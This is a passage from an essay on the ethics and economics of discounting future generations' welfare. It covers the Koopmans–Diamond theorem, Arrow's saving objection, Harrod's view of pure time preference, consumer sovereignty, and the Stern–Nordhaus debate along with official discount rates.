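The first objection is mathematical. A planner who does not discount may have no best plan. David Gale imagined infinitely many generations sharing a cake that never spoils and never grows. Suppose each generation's utility is the square root of the size of its slice. If one generation eats the whole cake, total utility is 1. If four generations share it equally, the total is 2, and if a hundred do, it is 10. Sharing the cake equally among more generations always raises the total, but sharing it equally among all of them would leave each with nothing, which is the worst outcome. No plan is therefore best. Ramsey's community avoids this problem because its capital is productive.

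In the 1960s, Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond proved a more general result about formulas that assign a number to every possible infinite sequence of utilities, with one utility for each generation. No such formula can give all generations equal weight if it is both continuous and monotonic. Continuity means that sequences that differ very little get nearly the same number. Monotonicity means that one sequence gets a higher number than another if it is better for at least one generation and worse for none.

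The economist Kenneth Arrow called this a crushing answer to those who would not discount. His lecture *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (Arrow 1995, published in 1999) gives an example that is easier to grasp. In it, only the first generation can invest, and each pound it gives up yields a tiny benefit to every later generation for ever. Without discounting, its loss is finite and the total gain to later generations is infinite, so it ought to keep investing until it has nothing left.

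One way around this problem is to rank plans without assigning each a single number. Under the overtaking criterion, which Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, one plan is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total of utility never falls behind. Compare a plan that yields 3 units of utility a year for ten years and 8 a year for ever after with one that always yields 5. The first plan's running total is behind for sixteen years and ahead from the seventeenth, so it ranks higher, although both plans have infinite totals. Some plans cannot be ranked under this criterion, because each can keep overtaking the other. The criterion also gives no best way to share Gale's cake.

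Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, instead drop the assumption that the future is certain to be infinite, and apply the extinction risk discount. This gives a well-defined total if individual utility has upper and lower limits and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With 100 million births a year and a constant 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the expected number of future births is about 100 billion. If births grew by 0.2% a year for ever, the expected number would be infinite and the method would fail. When the method works, everyone who actually lives counts equally, as Sidgwick wanted.

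Chichilnisky and colleagues also point out that Koopmans set out to define impatience in a single consumer, and that Diamond has denied that such results should determine how society treats later generations. But they accept that the same mathematics applies to generations. Arrow could also reply that a sound ethical ranking should work for any physically possible choice, even a strange one.

Even if he is right, the theorem does little to justify a substantial discount rate, because a rate of 0.001% satisfies continuity and monotonicity as well as 3% does.

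### Does a zero rate demand too much saving?

The second objection concerns the size of the sacrifice, and it applies to very low rates as well as to zero. Suppose that all income comes from capital, that the return r never changes, and that η is constant. By the Ramsey formula, consumption should grow at (r − ρ)/η a year. Capital has to grow at the same rate, and if the community saves a share s of its income, capital grows at s times r. The best share is therefore:

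s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

Ramsey had already worked out this case. In his encyclopedia entry, Dasgupta sets r at 5% and uses values of ρ and η from three economists' studies of climate change. The last row below adds a higher η.

| Values from | ρ | η | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Cline (1992) | 0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| William Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 40% |
| Nicholas Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 98% |
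| Higher η | 0 | 3 | 33% |

Dasgupta calls the 98% saving rate outlandish, especially because the model prescribes it however poor the community is. He agrees with Koopmans that it is foolish to settle on ρ = 0 before checking how it would affect the distribution of well-being across generations.

Arrow took published estimates of η to be 1.5 or less, which implies saving at least two-thirds of income if ρ is zero. He found this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He supported this view with Ramsey's remark about excessive saving, and took the 1925 talk as a sign that Ramsey agreed with him when "in a less moral mode". He concluded that ρ must be positive, and very tentatively suggested a value of about 1%.

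With ρ at 1%, η at 1.5 and r at 5%, the community should still save 53% of its income, so discounting at 1% does not answer the complaint. To bring the share down to 20%, ρ would have to be 3.5%, and happiness a century from now would then count for about 3% as much as happiness today. Few people who find a saving rate of two-thirds incredible would readily accept that weight.

The figures depend at least as much on η. Doubling Stern's η to 2 halves the saving share from 98% to 49%, with ρ unchanged. At his value of 1, utility has no upper limit, so there is no Bliss and Ramsey's method doesn't apply. Ramsey's table implies an η of about 1.6 at £200, which is why his family saves so much. An η of 3 gives a more moderate answer, but Beard and Kaczmarek quote Stern and a co-author, who observed that at this value it would be worth taking money from a rich person for someone with a fifth of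 the resources even if over 99% of it were lost on the way. Anyone who raises η to reduce the saving required of the present generation ought to accept that much redistribution among people alive today.

The model also exaggerates the sacrifice by leaving out technical progress. Ramsey noted that we have less reason to save for later people if they will be richer because of inventions that cost us little. Chichilnisky and colleagues argue that rapid progress in renewable energy is steadily weakening the objection that not discounting requires excessive saving. Dasgupta's "capital" includes education, health and the natural world, most of which national accounts omit, so his percentages cannot be directly compared with official saving rates.

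Arrow's complaint is about what we may ask of people, and he did not claim that later happiness is worth less. He still found the principle that all generations deserve equal treatment appealing, but thought that nobody has to comply with it fully. He proposed that each generation give extra weight to its own utility and treat all later ones alike, or at least all the distant ones. Since each generation controls only its own saving, it has to guess what its successors will do with what it leaves them, a problem that Ramsey had assumed away. Arrow argued that saving would then follow much the same path as if everyone discounted at a constant rate, although nobody did. This is a version of the argument from partiality, and it would permit a generation to save less than Ramsey's rule requires even if the people of 2126 count for as much as we do.

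## Harrod in 1948, and whether governments should disregard impatience

Harrod (1948), in *Towards a dynamic economics*, dismissed the term "pure time preference" as "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Harrod, an Oxford economist and follower of Keynes, used the phrase in a lecture on the supply of saving, one of a series he gave at the University of London in February 1947. According to Robinson, it is part of his advice that governments should ignore pure time preference when they plan the economy, although it sounds like a rebuke to impatient people when quoted alone.

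Harrod thought poorly of impatient people. He described impatience as "reinforced by animal appetite" and "stronger in primitive than in civilized man", much as the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk had written in 1888 about children, labourers and "savages". Pigou had blamed impatience on poor foresight and Ramsey had blamed it on a weak imagination, but Harrod blamed it on greed and a lack of self-control. His account avoids one objection to Pigou's, because a man can foresee his old age perfectly and still give in to the desire for a new car. But Harrod, like Pigou, still needs Sidgwick's maxim of prudence to argue against a man who calmly cares less about his old age. Harrod's word "rapacity" also fits a generation that uses up what its successors will need better than someone who spends his own pension early.

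Robinson adds that Harrod saw a use for impatience. Harrod feared a slump in which people saved too much and bought too little to keep everyone in work, and impatience encouraged them to buy. This is compatible with his advice to planners, since a vice can help in a slump without being a guide to how much a nation should invest.

He did not want planners to save too much either. Boianovsky (2015), in *Optimum saving and growth*, notes that on the same page Harrod criticised the "ruthless saving" of the Soviet Union's first Five-Year Plan. The Soviet planners had overlooked the falling marginal utility of income, and so took goods from very poor people to benefit people who would be less poor.

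### Ramsey without Bliss

Harrod took his theory of saving from Ramsey. They corresponded about the details of Ramsey's model in 1929. In 1936 and 1938 Harrod endorsed its result that someone without pure time preference should save until marginal utility falls at the rate of interest. Boianovsky calls the 1948 chapter entirely Ramseyan.

That condition determines how fast consumption should grow, but not its starting level. Ramsey had settled the level by working back from Bliss. Harrod tried supposing that everyone knew a nuclear explosion would vaporise the globe in a given number of years, so the community had to plan its consumption up to that date. He then considered how people actually feel about their own old age and their heirs, but found he could not build a precise theory on such guesses.

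Twelve years later, Harrod (1960), in *Second Essay in Dynamic Theory*, returned to what he now called an abortive attempt. He started from the way an individual divides consumption between this year and next:

u(C₀) = R × T × u(C₁)

Here u(C) is the marginal utility of consumption, R is what £1 grows to in a year, and T is the weight the person puts on next year's utility. Someone who discounts at about 5% has a T of 0.95. When Harrod moves from what people do to what would be best for the community, he sets T at 1. "There ought not to be a time preference", he writes, and a planning authority should presumably disregard it. He offers no argument for this. With T at 1, the equation becomes:

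natural rate of interest = growth of income per head / e

Harrod's natural rate is the rate an economy needs to achieve the best growth its population and technology allow. His e is the inverse of η, so his formula is the Ramsey formula with ρ set to zero.

The equation led Harrod to correct what he called a cardinal mistake in his 1948 book. He had thought that if saving became so plentiful that the government had to spend the surplus, interest should fall to zero. But suppose that rising incomes reduce the marginal utility of goods by 3% a year. An investment that yields 2% then takes goods from people now, when they need them more, and returns too few extra goods later to make up for it. Interest should therefore stay at 3% and reach zero only when output per head stops growing.

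Harrod's own estimates show that a discount rate can be high without any pure time preference. Boianovsky reports that Harrod cited econometric studies putting e at about 0.5, which makes η about 2, and that in 1973 he guessed that British income per head would grow at 5% a year. Together these give a natural rate of about 10%, at which £1 in fifty years' time is worth less than a penny today. A year earlier, the American government had required its agencies to use the same rate, on the basis of company profits. Harrod's figure depended on his growth forecast, though, and growth of 5% a year for a century would make people about 130 times richer.

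By then Harrod had given up Bliss. He thought it was static and had no place in a theory of growth, and that it was useless in practice because nobody can compare today's utility with utility at Bliss. In 1963 he added that Ramsey had misunderstood where growth comes from. Income per head grows mainly because of technical progress and a better-trained workforce, and a nation needs enough new capital to support that growth. If each extra £1 of yearly output requires £4 of capital, and output can grow by 3% a year, the nation should save 12% of its income, compared with the 60% Ramsey recommended for a family with £500.

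Robert Solow, who had built the leading growth model of the 1950s, objected in a letter of September 1960 that Harrod's new equation took future interest rates as given. If capital yields less as more of it accumulates, saving today lowers the return on later saving, and the planner must again solve Ramsey's harder problem. Amartya Sen was puzzled that a growth rate fixed by population and technology should automatically count as the best one. In 1963 Harrod denied that economists' recommendations generally involve value judgments and said the "happiness principle" was enough. But adding up happiness without regard to its date is itself the value judgment in dispute. Harrod dropped Bliss, and with it the belief that thrift drives growth, but he kept the zero rate of pure time preference, which he treated as too obvious to defend.

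### Should a democracy adopt its citizens' impatience?

Harrod was more willing than Pigou to make people save. In his 1960 article he says that T may be much lower than 1 in developing countries, which reduces saving, and that the state may then need to run a budget surplus or impose a compulsory levy. Critics could object by asking what entitles a government to overrule citizens who prefer to consume now.

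The economist Otto Eckstein had already raised the issue in 1957, and Robinson describes his position as a direct application of consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own preferences should decide what an economy provides. In 1963 Stephen Marglin called Pigou's distrust of those preferences "authoritarian". Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz wrote in 1970 that they could hardly see why economists who accept people's other preferences should disregard their preferences about time. It seems arbitrary for a government to accept its citizens' preference for whisky over wine but question their preference for consuming this year rather than next.

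Philosophers have attacked the comparison on several grounds. Robert Goodin saw no more reason for policy to copy people's impatience than to copy their inability to think about large numbers. John Broome's reply is more interesting because it grants that people should be free to make foolish choices. Broome argues that liberals respect such choices because they value people's deciding for themselves, not because the choices are good. When a government has to decide anyway, as it does about a reservoir, there is no individual decision to respect, and the government should do what is best for those affected. A citizen could answer that electing a government is also a way of deciding. But Rawls pointed out that a democrat may think the majority wrong without wanting any other form of government, and that a public decision about saving is especially open to question because the people it may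 injure are absent.

The greatest weakness in the appeal to consumer sovereignty is that the unborn are absent from today's markets. A woman who drinks too much wine mostly harms herself, but if her generation burns too much coal, the harm falls on people who can't yet vote or buy anything. Consumer sovereignty gives her authority over her own consumption, and only a further principle could give her authority over theirs. But market interest rates also fail to reflect the wishes of poor people who would like to borrow and can't get credit, and counting those wishes would push the rate up.

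Eden (2023) shows that a planner who respects people's impatience about their own lives, but gives every generation's lifetime well-being equal weight, would let the old consume much less than the young. Suppose that everybody discounts their own later utility at 4% a year and that η is 1. The planner then gives what people feel at eighty only about a tenth of the weight of what they feel at twenty, so at any given date the best plan gives an eighty-year-old about a tenth of what a twenty-year-old consumes. For equal consumption at all ages to be best, the planner would have to discount later generations' lifetimes at the same 4%. Harrod's planner avoids the problem by ignoring impatience within lives as well as between them.

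Another difficulty is that citizens discount the future at different rates. Suppose half the population discounts at 1% a year and half at 5%, and both halves get equal say by averaging the weights they put on each future date. The average weight falls at 3% a year at first. For dates a century away, the impatient half's weights are so small that the average falls at only about 1.1% a year, so the patient half ends up deciding about the distant future. *Collective intertemporal choice* (2015) points out that such disagreement creates difficulties that an individual with a constant rate does not face. If the population's grandchildren average their weights in the same way, starting again at 3%, they will want to undo their grandparents' plan. A vote on a single rate would avoid this, but it would ignore everyone who preferred another rate.

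### What people want together

Eckstein and Marglin were more cautious than the word "authoritarian" suggests. They thought that what people do with their own money may not reveal what they want their government to do, and that people may prefer a lower discount rate for public projects than for private purchases.

Sen gave a reason for this, known as the isolation argument. Imagine a hundred people who can each save £1, and suppose that every pound saved gives the next generation £2. Each person values a pound of her own at 1, a pound for anyone else alive at 0.1, and a pound for someone in the next generation at 0.3. If she saves alone, she gives up 1 and the next generation gets £2, which she values at only 0.6, so she spends her pound. If a law makes all hundred save, she loses 1 for her own pound and 9.9 for the other ninety-nine, a total of 10.9. But the next generation gets £200, which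 she values at 60. She can therefore sensibly vote for the law even though she would not save without it.

Her vote depends on how much she cares about her contemporaries. If she valued their pounds at 0.7, the law would cost her about 70 and she would vote against it. So the argument doesn't guarantee that people want more saving collectively than separately. But it does show that market behaviour is poor evidence of what they want collectively, since she spends her own pound whichever way she would vote. Robinson notes that other economists disputed the relevance of the distinction, and some continued to rely on market data alone.

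Solow's best-known remark on the subject is about this collective choice. In 1974 he wrote that a community "in solemn conclave assembled, so to speak", should act "as if" it had no pure time preference. He was talking about what people should do when they deliberate as a body, and his "as if" allows them to remain impatient when they spend and save as individuals.

But everyone in the conclave is alive. Arrow observes that generations can't bargain over decisions about the future, because only one generation is present to make them. A democracy will therefore base policy on a zero rate only if enough living people think it should. Voters can, however, hold moral opinions about posterity as well as preferences about their own spending, and a government that acts on those opinions is hardly overruling them.

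### Stern, Nordhaus and the market

The question of whose preferences should count became urgent when economists had to estimate the cost of climate change. Stern discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year for the risk of extinction and not at all for impatience. Nordhaus objected that a discount rate should be consistent with the returns people get on their investments. Eden gives their consumption discount rates as 6% for Nordhaus in 2007, based on the return on capital, and 1.5% for Stern in 2008, based on fairness between generations. Preventing £1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about £226 today at Stern's rate and about £3 at Nordhaus's.

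One can argue for using market returns without assuming that anyone is impatient. If £100 invested in business at 6% grows to about £1,840 in fifty years, and £100 spent on cutting emissions at a return of 2% produces benefits of about £270, then people in fifty years would be better off with the business investment. An official who cared about them as much as about the living should therefore choose it. Arrow called reasoning from market returns "descriptive" and Stern's kind of reasoning "ethical". He accepted the argument for market returns provided that the return does not fall as more is invested and that the government can itself invest in private business.

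Governments in mixed economies generally pay for climate policy through taxes, and most of that money comes out of people's consumption instead of their investments. Cancelling a £100 climate policy would therefore not put £100 into business, because people would spend much of it on things like holidays and cars. The official then has to ask how much the living should give up for later people, and she cannot answer that from the return on capital alone.

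The rate of return also does not determine the value of ρ. In the Ramsey formula, with consumption growing at 2% a year, a return of 6% implies that ρ is 4% if η is 1, 2% if η is 2, and zero if η is 3. Nordhaus could have kept his 6% and agreed with Harrod about impatience if he had accepted the stronger preference for helping the poor that a high η implies.

It is also unclear which market return to use. American officials based their 10% rate in 1972 on a study of returns on corporate investment, and lowered it to 7% in 1992 on the basis of a later study. Arrow thought both rates indefensible even on descriptive grounds, because company returns include a reward for risk. Short-term US Treasury bills, which carry very little risk, paid an average of 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978. With that return, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the formula gives a ρ of minus 1%, as if people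 cared more about the future than the present. Few economists would draw that conclusion, but it is at least as well supported as the claim that investors' behaviour proves they are impatient, with a ρ of 4%.

### What experts recommend and officials use

Economists who specialise in discounting don't agree on ρ either. *Collective intertemporal choice* cites a 2014 survey in which Moritz Drupp and his colleagues asked these experts what rate they would recommend for judging public projects. In the version published in 2018, which drew on more than 200 experts, the average recommendation for ρ was 1.1% and the median 0.5%, but the most common answer was zero. A minority raised the average by recommending much higher rates, up to 8%. Professional opinion cannot settle an ethical question, but the survey shows that support for a zero rate is no longer confined to Cambridge and Oxford.

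Governments have been less willing to disregard impatience in their official guidance. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, used the Ramsey formula to reach a standard discount rate of 3.5%. Expected growth accounted for 2 percentage points, with η at 1, and the risk of catastrophe for 1 point. The Treasury labelled the remaining half point pure time preference. For projects with very long-term effects, it also told officials to try a lower rate that left out the half point.

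American guidance has usually relied on market returns, so it has had no separate figure for ρ. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to use discount rates of both 3%, based on the return on government bonds, and 7%, based on the return on private capital. In 2023 it replaced these with a single rate of 2%, again based mainly on government bonds. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to bring back the 2003 guidance.
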